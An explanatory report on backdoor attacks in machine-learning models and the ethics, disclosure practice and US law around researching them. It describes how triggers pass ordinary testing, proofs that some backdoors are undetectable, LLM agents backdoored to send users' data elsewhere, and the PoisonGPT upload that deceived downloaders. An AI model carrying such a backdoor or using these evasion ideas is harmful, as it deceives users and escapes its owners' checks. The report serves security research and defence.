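# Backdoor-attack research: ethics, publication and disclosure in security and biomedical machine learning

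## What backdoor attacks are and why disclosing them is difficult

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The trigger makes the model give an answer that an attacker picked in advance, but otherwise the model works as its owner expects. Security researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, language models and systems that read brain signals, usually to find out how easily an attacker could do the same. A researcher who succeeds knows of a working attack and has to decide whom to warn, what to publish and when. The computer security field has developed practices for such decisions over about forty years, but these practices developed in response to software bugs and are poorly suited to backdoors.

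### How a backdoor gets past testing

A developer trains a machine-learning model by running a program that adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights, to fit a set of training data. For a classifier, the data are examples paired with the right labels, and the program adjusts the weights until the model's answers match those labels. The trained model is the resulting set of weights. Data poisoning means altering the training data so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. The attacker needs access to only some of the data. An attacker who runs the training or supplies the finished model can alter the model in more ways.

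A hypothetical classifier sorts chest X-rays into clear and abnormal. Its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on inputs without the attacker's trigger, is 95%. It also has a backdoor with an attack success rate of 99%, so if the attacker adds the trigger to 100 abnormal scans, the classifier labels 99 of them clear. A hospital that tests the model on 10,000 of its own scans will measure about 95% accuracy, as it would for an equally accurate model without a backdoor, because none of those scans carries the trigger. Even if ten of them did by accident, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is about half the chance variation between test sets of that size.

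Testing on more scans of the same sort hardly helps, because the attacker chooses the trigger and benefits from choosing a rare one. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes rarity as a requirement of the attack, because a trigger that appeared often in normal use would disrupt the model's ordinary work and make people suspicious.

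For most purposes, research on backdoor attacks began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which examined what could go wrong when a user pays someone else to train a model or downloads a ready-made one. In this scenario, the attacker controlled the training. Gu and colleagues took a handwritten-digit recogniser that was 99.5% accurate when honestly trained and built 90 backdoored versions, each made to label one particular digit as another when the trigger was present. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while at least 99.9% of images with the trigger got the attacker's label.

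Gu and colleagues then backdoored models that classify American street signs. When a stop sign carried a trigger the size of a sticky note, the models classified it as a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time. Their average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for the model without a backdoor. They also put a sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Partial retraining did not remove the backdoor's effect. After they adapted a backdoored model to Swedish signs using clean data, it scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

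The same pattern appears in much larger systems. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors in language-model agents, which are systems that use software tools on a person's behalf. A backdoored agent has a hidden behaviour that sends that person's data elsewhere. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time in every configuration, and scores on a standard benchmark fell by less than 1%.

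### Three kinds of finding

"We found a backdoor" can mean several things, and what a researcher ought to do next depends on which. *BadNets* contains an example of each.

In AI security, "flaw" is now commonly used in a broad sense to mean any condition or behaviour of an AI system that violates a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has occurred. A product flaw is a weakness in a particular named product or dataset. For example, Gu and colleagues found 22 entries in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection of ready-trained models, that listed no checksum, the digital fingerprint that lets a user confirm that a file is the one its author posted. Another model's listed checksum did not match the file on offer, and none of the 24 user comments on that model mentioned the mismatch. Whoever ran the collection could have acted on a report of these problems.

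A technique is a method that works on many models. The poisoning procedure in *BadNets*, for example, is not specific to any product and would work just as well without the Model Zoo.

The remaining kind is the harmful artefact. This is code, data or a trained model behind a paper that would do damage if someone used it, such as the backdoored sign classifier. Researchers who make such an artefact must decide who else may have it. Some owners release them on purpose. TrojAI, an IARPA research programme on backdoors, built large numbers of poisoned models so that people could practise finding them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page offers a batch of leftover models, some of which missed the release criteria because their accuracy or attack success rate was too low.

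A single case can fall into more than one of these categories. For example, a poisoned model that a researcher finds on a public site is both a harmful artefact and a flaw in a product with an owner. But most academic backdoor papers are about techniques, and techniques cause most of the problems discussed below.

### How disclosure works for ordinary software

Coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the usual process. CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University, is a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between the people who find flaws and the organisations concerned.

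A finder discovers the flaw and reports it to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. The vendor confirms the flaw, prioritises it against other work, and prepares a fix, ideally a patch, which is a small code change that removes the flaw. The finder, the vendor or the coordinator then publishes an advisory, usually with a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that gives everyone a common reference for the flaw. Finally, the deployers, the organisations that run the software, install the patch. If the vendor does not answer, or the finder cannot tell whose product is at fault, the coordinator steps in. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, run by the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, follows a similar process and includes both artificial intelligence and medical devices in its scope.

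The sequence depends on the assumptions that someone owns the defective thing, that a repair exists or soon will, and that a deployer can tell from a version number whether the repair is needed.

### Where a backdoor technique breaks the sequence

The first difficulty is deciding whom to tell, because a technique may have no single vendor. A method that poisons image classifiers concerns those who publish image datasets, those who train models on them, those who host the models and those who install them in clinics. It may also concern people who never touch the data. Schneier (2022), in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*, described work by Clifford, Shumailov and others who planted a backdoor during compilation, the step that converts a finished model into a form particular hardware can run. Ross Anderson, one of them, concluded that trusting a model means establishing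 the origin of everything that went into it. That includes the software tools and even the order in which the training data arrived, each of which has a different supplier.

Official guidance is still written as if there is someone to report a flaw to. In July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and foreign partners issued joint advice for software manufacturers and online service providers, summarised in WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026). This advice suits a flaw in a named product. For flaws in learning algorithms, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* found no apparent clear line of communication between the researchers who know about the flaws and the people who run systems built on those algorithms.

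Even when a researcher finds someone to tell about a backdoor, it may be unclear what that person should fix. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) list this difficulty first when comparing machine-learning weaknesses with conventional ones in *Securing AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so there is rarely a faulty line of code to correct, and the obvious remedy is to clean the data and retrain. That can cost more than the owner will pay. OpenAI once left a known bug in its language model GPT-3 because it did not think the bug serious enough to justify retraining, at an estimated $4.6 million. The bug was not a backdoor, but retraining the model to remove one would cost the same. CERT/CC, which has met this problem as a coordinator, acknowledges in *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and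 Response* that in AI it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability might mean.

Less demanding remedies exist, but they have limits. AFCEA, a defence-electronics association, quoted a TrojAI official who described training a smaller model from the larger one as "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". By that description, the method may leave other triggers in place, and it requires another round of training. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Their method queries the model at random related points and combines the answers, so that no single corrupted answer decides the result. It requires the true pattern in the data to be mathematically simple, such as a nearly straight-line relationship, and they called their results preliminary evidence for real-world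 models.

Calling retraining a "patch" tends to obscure the fact that it removes only one backdoor from one model. The attack technique still works, and the next model trained on data from unknown sources is as vulnerable as the last.

### Why no one can say which models carry a backdoor

The last step in the sequence, in which deployers check whether they need the fix, fails for two reasons. Lohn and Hoffman gave the practical reason, which is that many owners adapt a shared base model to their own data, so each copy differs and people can no longer tell from a version number who has the weakness.

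The other reason is that the buyer of a model may have no feasible way to detect a backdoor before using it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it tell any applicant how to alter a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

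In the formal version, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h that outputs +1 or −1. A dishonest procedure produces a classifier g and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input x and efficiently compute a nearly identical input x′ for which g(x′) = −g(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell g from h. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist, assuming that the attacker does the training, that the person checking has only a realistic amount of computing power, and that certain standard problems in cryptography are hard to solve.

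The theorem's scope depends on what the checker can inspect. If the checker can only submit inputs and read outputs, then for any model, finding even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ would be as hard as forging a digital signature. This assumes only that some unforgeable signature scheme exists, so a break in one particular scheme would not overturn the result. An engineer who could look inside the model might spot the signature-checking mechanism, as The Next Web's *Machine learning has an alarming threat* (2022) pointed out. For a checker who also has the weights and training data, Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability only for certain simple models, including networks with a single hidden layer. In those cases, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov,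 Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a related result for a restricted class of deep networks.

Many backdoors can still be detected, but the theorem rules out a universal scan that a hospital could run on any model from an untrusted supplier, with a negative result proving the model safe.

The most common attacks are also weaker than the ones in the theorem. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can act only through the labels of poisoned training data. Training that installs the backdoor must have learned the rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately. This helps someone who already has such examples, perhaps because a researcher reported a specific poisoned model and shared them.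 It is much less useful to an owner who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, and Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

Backdoor detectors are improving but are still unreliable. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor in its own tests, but its original version also flagged two of six clean models, both of which had been trained at a different speed. A correction removed those false alarms, though for one model family the alarm threshold was still based on a single clean example. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise of a different published scanner, which lets a suspect language model generate text freely in case it reveals the trigger. Only one output in 512 was related to the backdoor. Tools like these can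 justify examining a model more closely, but an advisory should not tell every deployer to run one and assume the model is safe if it flags nothing.

### Three views on publication

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what to do, and the positions fall into roughly three camps.

Some would publish everything, because if vendors cannot repair their models, users carry the risk and cannot manage it unless someone describes it to them. Lohn and Hoffman leaned this way in 2022. They wanted disclosure to users as well as vendors, including working demonstrations of attacks, partly because a demonstration may be the only way for a user to test a customised model. They thought this fairly safe because attacks on machine learning tended to be unreliable outside the laboratory. That reassurance only partly applies to backdoors, which work very reliably once they are in place, as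 the stop sign showed, but it is doubtful whether an attacker could get the access that most experiments assume.

Others would coordinate before publishing, because an early announcement gives attackers a period in which they know of the flaw and no one has a defence. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* normally calls for publication 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues for a similar order with jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards), in which the developer is told first, and users and the wider public are told when it is safe. This works well for a product flaw, but an embargo (a period in which those who know agree to keep quiet) on a technique may end with everyone as exposed as when it began.

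The third camp would withhold some results, perhaps permanently. They argue that if no fix is coming, full details help attackers immediately and defenders hardly at all, so researchers should publish a warning but withhold the code or the poisoned model. The British government has gone further for conventional software. According to Lohn and Hoffman, it does not disclose flaws in products that are "vulnerable-by-design", because it sees no security benefit in fixing a single flaw in such a product. They objected that applying the same reasoning to machine learning would leave many users unaware that the systems they use are vulnerable. CERT/CC also objects to silence, because in its experience other people routinely find the same flaws, and finders who see no responsible way to disclose them often publish on their own to pressure the vendor into acting. This is a strong reason not to hide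 the existence of a technique, but a much weaker reason to release a ready-made poisoned model, since researchers can warn the public without releasing it.

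## Ethical review before the study begins

Researchers make many of the choices that determine whom an attack could harm before they discuss whether to publish it. These include which data to poison and whether to test on their own machines or on a service that other people use. A backdoor study on a private copy of a public dataset will usually harm nobody unless something leaves the laboratory, but the same study on a live model-sharing site can mislead strangers within hours. Often no outside body checks these choices in advance, so the researchers have to do it themselves.

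### The Menlo Report's four principles

The usual framework is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the 1979 Belmont Report, the basis of US rules on medical and behavioural experiments, to research on computers and networks. It keeps Belmont's three principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

Respect for persons means obtaining informed consent and protecting people who are less able to protect themselves. The Menlo Report extends this to people who are not subjects of the study but are affected by it through the systems they use. In a backdoor study on chest X-rays, the principle covers the patients whose scans are in the training data. It also covers the dataset's maintainers if the researchers plan to secretly add poisoned scans to see whether anyone notices.

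Beneficence means weighing probable harm against probable benefit and designing the study to reduce the harm. The benefit of a backdoor study is mostly knowledge, so the researchers should be able to name someone who would act differently because of the result. If earlier papers have shown that an attack works on a type of classifier, researchers may learn very little by repeating it on another hospital's scans, but they still produce another poisoned model.

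Justice concerns who bears the risk and who benefits. A leaked medical model with a backdoor is most dangerous to clinics that rely on free downloads and have no security staff, while the first to benefit from the paper are its authors and large companies that can afford new defences. A team can partly correct this by also testing a defence that a small clinic could run.

Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to check the relevant laws, contracts and dataset terms of use, and to be open enough about their methods that others can hold them to account.

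USENIX, an association that runs one of the leading security conferences, encourages authors to apply each principle to each affected party, because the principles can conflict. For example, a large benefit may outweigh a small harm under beneficence, but respect for persons still requires consent. Authors who face a conflict should explain which principle they followed and why. In its guidelines, USENIX warns them not to make a decision first and then look for an argument to support it, and adds that sometimes the most ethical course is not to do the research.

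The Department of Homeland Security has marked the Menlo Report as archived and has not replaced it, according to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025). This changes little in practice, since the report was always guidance, not regulation, and security conferences still refer authors to it. But it was written before most research on backdoors in neural networks.

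Researchers also apply ethical review unevenly. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four top security conferences published in 2024. Where authors discussed ethics, they concentrated on board approval, the protection of human subjects and responsible disclosure. Few discussed how they had balanced harms against benefits, which is likely to be the main ethical question for a backdoor study on public data.

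### Working out who is affected

Researchers can do little with the principles until they know whom to apply them to. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for identifying these stakeholders. It defines a stakeholder as any individual or organisation that can influence, or could be affected by, a system or the work done on it. Direct stakeholders take part in the research or interact with it, and indirect stakeholders experience its consequences.

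The ethical analysis begins as soon as the team has a research goal. The team lists everyone the subject affects and asks what risks its proposed method would expose each of them to. It changes the design to remove avoidable risks, then reviews the list again once it has a detailed plan, because new stakeholders tend to appear at that point.

None of the guide's four worked examples concerns machine learning, but its categories carry over. Suppose a team wants to know whether someone who contributes a small share of the scans in a public X-ray dataset could plant a backdoor in classifiers trained on it. Its analysis might look like this:

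| Stakeholder | How the study could affect them | What the team can settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the dataset | Someone re-identifies them, or their scans serve a purpose they did not expect | Follow the dataset's terms and publish no altered scans |
| Dataset maintainers | They lose users' trust and have to check their data for tampering | Poison a private copy, and plan when to tell them |
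| Hospitals and their future patients | A poisoned model reaches a clinic, or an attacker copies the method | Keep the model offline and decide when to delete it |
| Attackers | They learn what works | Decide early which details a defender would need |
| Other researchers | They reuse a poisoned file without knowing what it is | Label every poisoned file, including backups |
| The research team | It faces legal claims or loses an account | Get written permission from whoever owns the data and machines |

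The line between direct and indirect stakeholders can be unclear. For one of their own studies, Davis and colleagues list attackers as direct stakeholders in the discussion but as indirect stakeholders in the summary. The category matters little as long as attackers are included.

The choice of method matters far more. Davis and colleagues observe that the research problem determines who is exposed to risk, and the method determines how it reaches them. If the X-ray team contributed its poisoned scans to the real dataset, it would be studying much the same question, but the maintainers would become unwitting participants and everyone who downloaded the data would be at risk.

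Davis and colleagues also worry about excessive ethical review, because criminals and hostile governments do not consult ethics boards, and a field that stops studying attacks will fall further behind them. They want reviewers to assess harm to real stakeholders rather than "overblown hypothetical ones". That seems right for most backdoor experiments. If the team works on a private copy and keeps the poisoned model to itself, the ethical analysis should be short and the study should usually go ahead.

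### Why review boards rarely see this work

In the United States, a university's ethics committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), and its authority comes mainly from a federal regulation called the Common Rule. The rule covers research with human subjects that a federal agency conducts or funds, though many universities apply it more widely. Under the rule, a human subject is a living person from whom the researcher gets information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses or generates.

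An attack on a public, de-identified dataset may meet neither condition for review, because the researchers never interact with the patients and cannot readily identify them. A board that decides it has nothing to review is applying the rule correctly, since the rule exists to protect the people whom researchers study. A backdoor mostly endangers other people, such as the patients of a hospital that later installs the model.

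Even if a board accepts the case, under the Common Rule it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks of the research. A criminal's later use of a published attack is arguably one of those effects.

Boards also often lack the expertise to judge security research. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that boards work across disciplines and may decline to review questions about vulnerability disclosure. Some countries have no equivalent board. USENIX therefore tells authors that they must still consider the ethics themselves, even if a board approves their study.

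The rule applies to some backdoor studies. A team that records EEG from volunteers, or asks radiologists to work with a poisoned model's output, is studying people and needs a board's decision before it starts. In doubtful cases the team should ask the board for a written determination rather than decide for itself, because it has an obvious interest in the answer.

Security conferences have partly filled the gap in ethical review by creating their own ethics committees and requiring ethics statements, but the committees mostly review finished work. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues describe this as a recurring concern in the literature and list several proposals for earlier review. One is preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before collecting data, as medical researchers do. Another is a network of federated review boards that would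 examine security studies early. A third is a set of self-assessment questions on vulnerability disclosure that existing boards could adopt.

A team doesn't need to wait for any of these. USENIX suggests asking how someone not involved in the research would evaluate its ethics. The simplest way to find out is to show such a person the plan before it is final.

### Dual-use policy covers biology

Backdoor research is dual-use in the ordinary sense because its results can serve both protection and harm. The term has a much narrower meaning in US government policy. The current framework, from May 2024, covers "dual use research of concern" and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, a subject that became contentious during the H5N1 influenza dispute. It requires extra review of federally funded life-science experiments that involve particular agents or toxins and could reasonably produce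 certain dangerous results, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement. A laboratory that works with pathogens therefore has to ask its funder which requirements apply.

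Neither the 2024 policy nor the order covers an attack on a medical model, because a model that reads X-rays or EEG recordings is not a biological agent and a backdoor in it does not make a pathogen more dangerous. The 2024 policy mentions computation only to encourage institutions to watch for models that could help someone design a dangerous agent. A backdoor in a model that designs viruses would come closer to being covered. Researchers studying an ordinary diagnostic model cannot rely on dual-use review to catch a problem, however serious the medical consequences might be.

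### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, tries to spread the work of managing risk across the whole research system. It makes six recommendations, two for each of three audiences.

It asks individual researchers to:

1. disclose more in their papers, including the motivation, the possible consequences and the computing power used;
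2. make discussion of those consequences a normal part of research.

It asks research leaders, such as heads of laboratories, to:

3. review possible consequences earlier in a project;
4. commend researchers who point out harmful ones.

It asks conferences and journals to:

5. include authors' engagement with consequences in the criteria for peer review;
6. set up a separate process for judging papers by their risk.

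The Partnership wants authors to concentrate on the extra capability their own paper creates and to cite earlier work for dangers the whole field shares. A backdoor paper that follows this advice will say less about the general threat of poisoned models and more about whether its method needs less data or less access than earlier ones. The figure for computing power also helps a reader judge who could repeat the attack, since many more people can use a method that runs on a laptop than one that needs a data centre.

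The third recommendation would most affect an experiment's design, because it applies while the plan can still change. The Partnership found that academia generally had no process for reviewing research risks apart from IRBs. Its remedy can be as simple as a supervisor asking about consequences when a student first proposes an idea. Like the Menlo Report, though, the recommendations are not binding.

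### The "hypocrite commits" to Linux

The best-known failure of advance review in computer security involved ordinary software, not machine learning. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a malicious contributor could get vulnerabilities into open-source software by disguising them as small fixes. They sent several patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, from email accounts that hid their identities. Three of the patches were deliberately faulty, and none of those three entered the kernel.

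The maintainers who reviewed the patches had not agreed to take part in an experiment and did not know they were in one. Wu and Lu had not consulted their university's review board, because they believed they were studying a process rather than people.

The paper's four reviewers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy placed it in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but the others did not take it up. After Lu posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, critics objected that the study had used human subjects without consent, and the conference's chairs asked the authors to consult their institutional review board. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

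In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) defended the experiment as safe. They wrote that they had stepped in before anyone could adopt a faulty patch, and that they had kept each patch under five lines to save the maintainers' time. They still apologised for wasting some of that time, and said they had not been able to think of a better design.

The dispute became much worse in April 2021, when the same group submitted new patches from an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, banned contributions from the university, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. Kernel developers then began to re-examine the group's earlier work. The university later said in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021)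 that the April patches were of poor quality but submitted in good faith.

In *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021), the researchers now apologised without reservation. They explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for the faulty patches. They also said that the developers were re-evaluating 190 patches unrelated to the experiment. Most of the extra work thus came from the loss of trust, and Wu and Lu's precautions had done nothing to limit that work. Two days later Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, writing that they should have involved the community's leaders beforehand.

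The conference's programme committee published its own findings in IEEE S&P (2021). It concluded that the study had violated people's autonomy and had not followed the Menlo Report's guidelines, and that the review board had received too little detail about the experiment. The committee also faulted itself for missing its own reviewer's concern and for letting the researchers seek the board's opinion after doing the study.

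The Linux maintainers had no arrangement with the University of Minnesota that allowed it to test them without asking. Some people thought the reaction excessive. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader pointed out that companies send their staff fake phishing emails without asking each employee. Another replied that somebody senior has authorised those tests, and that employees have probably accepted such monitoring as a condition of their job.

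The exchange suggests that Wu and Lu could have kept the element of surprise by asking maintainers to agree to an unannounced test at some point in the following year, having the project's leaders approve the plan, and explaining everything afterwards. The programme committee proposed a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project, which it thought would have produced equal or better science with much less potential for harm. Reviewers in a simulation may be more careful than usual, but the researchers could give them far more than three patches to examine.

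Three patches were too few to show much. Even if the maintainers had approved all three, a true approval rate of only 37% would produce that result about one time in twenty. The developers actually rejected the faulty patches for various reasons, some perhaps unrelated to the planted bugs, and the committee found no convincing evidence for the paper's main claims. Wu and Lu already had better material in the 138 earlier patches they had collected, in which other people had introduced bugs, and they could study those without deceiving anyone.

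### PoisonGPT on Hugging Face

The second case, in 2023, did involve a machine-learning model. The security company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer certain questions falsely but otherwise behave normally. The subject of the question was, in effect, the trigger. Mithril Security's *PoisonGPT* describes how the company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's.

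The company warned visitors that the page did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only. It did not disclose that the model would spread disinformation, according to the AI Incident Database, and users downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking its terms of service. Those users could not have consented to a risk that the company concealed. The company also used EleutherAI's reputation and Hugging Face's service for a deception that Hugging Face's policy prohibited.

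Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023) reported that Mithril's chief executive, Daniel Huynh, and a colleague justified the exercise by citing the need to know where a language model comes from. The concern is legitimate, but the public upload did little to support it. A download count does not show how many people were fooled by the name and how many were curious about the model, and Mithril wrote that the impersonation relied on a user's error and was not difficult to defend against.

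Mithril could have shown on its own computers that the altered model passed ordinary tests while giving the false answers. To find out whether the name would mislead developers, it could have recruited some to choose models from a mock-up of the site and told them the purpose afterwards. If the test required the real site, Mithril could have asked Hugging Face's permission to post an unaltered copy of GPT-J-6B under the misleading name. Anyone misled would then have downloaded a model that worked normally.

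## Legal protection for researchers and legal duties to report

Mithril's upload of PoisonGPT broke Hugging Face's terms of service. Whether an experiment like that also breaks the law depends largely on whose computers and data it affects. In the United States, a team that plants a backdoor in its own copy of an open model faces little risk under computer-crime or copyright law, though it still has to follow the licences on the model and the data. The risk is higher if the team tests a model on a company's servers or puts poisoned files where other people will use them. In the European Union, product makers have to report certain real attacks and harms, but independent researchers generally have no duty to report what they find.

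### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access its owner allows. A team that trains and attacks a downloaded model on its own machine does neither. The law could apply to attacks on a model hosted on a company's servers, because every query uses the company's computers.

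Since May 2022, US Department of Justice policy has been that federal prosecutors should decline to charge people for good-faith security research. Section 9-48.000 of the department's manual for prosecutors defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Researchers must also design the work to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to improve the safety of the type of device or service they accessed, or of its users. A search for backdoors in a hosted model could meet this definition. An upload like PoisonGPT would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to avoid harm.

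The department also won't bring charges just because someone broke a public website's terms of service. But if a company clearly withdraws permission in writing, and the researcher receives and understands the notice, the department treats any later access as unauthorised. A researcher who gets such a notice should stop testing and take legal advice.

The DOJ's CFAA charging policy is only guidance for prosecutors, and defendants cannot enforce it in court. It does not affect civil liability under the CFAA, so a company can still sue (Mondaq, *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*). States also have their own computer-crime laws.

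The CFAA separately makes it an offence to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by sending code or information, which could apply to researchers who poison live systems. Someone with the right to upload files to a public dataset could still be charged if they meant the files to impair other people's systems. A prosecutor would have to prove that intent, which would be difficult if the team had kept its poisoned files on its own machines.

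### Copyright law and the 2024 refusal

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Models that anyone can download usually have no such lock, so the rule rarely affects research on a downloaded copy. It can apply when a model is encrypted inside a product, such as a scanner the researchers have bought.

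The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. The current list, in the Federal Register (2024), includes one for good-faith security research on computer programs. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. The work must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must not use the results in a way that helps people infringe copyright. The exemption gives no protection from the CFAA. It is also unsettled whether a model's weights alone count as a computer program, so a team that has to break a lock to reach them should consult a lawyer first.

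In the same round, the Librarian refused an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on generative AI, meaning research into harmful outputs such as biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing material. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration had supported an exemption and would have dropped the condition that researchers acquire the device lawfully or get permission. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, thought the research important but concluded that an exemption from section 1201 would not remove the obstacles to it, which came from companies' control of their own platforms.

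The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* found some good news in this reasoning, because the Copyright Office had accepted that using jailbreak prompts, evading rate limits and opening a new account after a ban do not in themselves violate section 1201. However, opening a new account could still count as unauthorised access under the CFAA if the company had clearly told the researcher to stay away.

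The refusal affects backdoor research less than bias research, because a backdoor is plainly a security flaw and fits the existing exemption. That exemption looks likely to continue. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. The remaining one, for repairing medical devices, drew opposition and must go through the full process again. The outcome won't affect security research on those devices, which the general security exemption covers.

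### Terms of service and licences

Contracts cover more than either statute because they can govern what researchers do with their own copy of a model or dataset. A model's licence may prohibit certain uses, and the agreement for a medical dataset may forbid researchers from sharing the scans, altered or not.

Terms for hosted models can be harder to work with. Longpre and Appel warn in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies' terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that broad readings of these phrases can deter people from looking for flaws. Searching systematically for a trigger could breach both prohibitions because it involves sending many automated queries to work out what the model has learned.

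A company that objects to the research can close the researcher's account without going to court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that the implicit threat of a ban already discourages safety research. Losing access could end a study that depends on one company's model.

### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that shields good-faith researchers from legal action or account suspension. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked the major AI companies to promise both protections. With legal protection alone, a researcher could still lose the account needed to finish the work.

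The main argument for legal protection is that users are worse off when researchers stay silent. Longpre and Appel report that many researchers do not disclose the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several. They want companies to publish rules for testing and to take legal action against a researcher only if there is evidence that the researcher broke those rules.

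Criminals could abuse the same promise. Someone caught attacking a service could claim to be a researcher, and the company might struggle to disprove it, because an attacker looking for a trigger may send the same queries as an academic. When the Department of Justice announced its 2022 policy, it said that a claim of research is "not a free pass" and gave the example of someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owner. HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, also excludes extortion from its general policy, *Safe Harbor*.

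These exclusions cover cases where the motive is obvious. In other cases, Longpre and Appel's condition works better because it depends on conduct. A company can check whether the tester stayed within the permitted systems and left other users' data alone. An attacker might follow every rule while learning about a flaw and then exploit it elsewhere, but they could already do that through an anonymous account.

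The objection is much stronger for experiments that plant a backdoor in a live service, because a poisoned upload can reach other users before anyone has examined the uploader's motives. Searching a hosted model for hidden behaviour is unlikely to hurt other users. A sensible safe harbour would cover the search and require specific permission for the upload.

Companies have begun to offer some protection. IBM (2025) adopted a safe harbour for good-faith research into security flaws, which should suit most backdoor work. OpenAI runs a programme that pays for good-faith reports of vulnerabilities. Before testing under any such programme, a researcher should check that its rules include legal protection and cover the model as well as the website around it.

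In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of authorisations and legal protections that organisations can offer to people who test their AI systems. CyberScoop reported that the framework builds on the Justice Department's policy and HackerOne's earlier safe harbour, and also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour. It can therefore protect some research that security-only promises do not cover. But adoption is voluntary, and organisations can authorise tests only on systems they control. A model-sharing site that agrees to an experiment, for example, cannot consent for the people who download the model.

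### State AI laws

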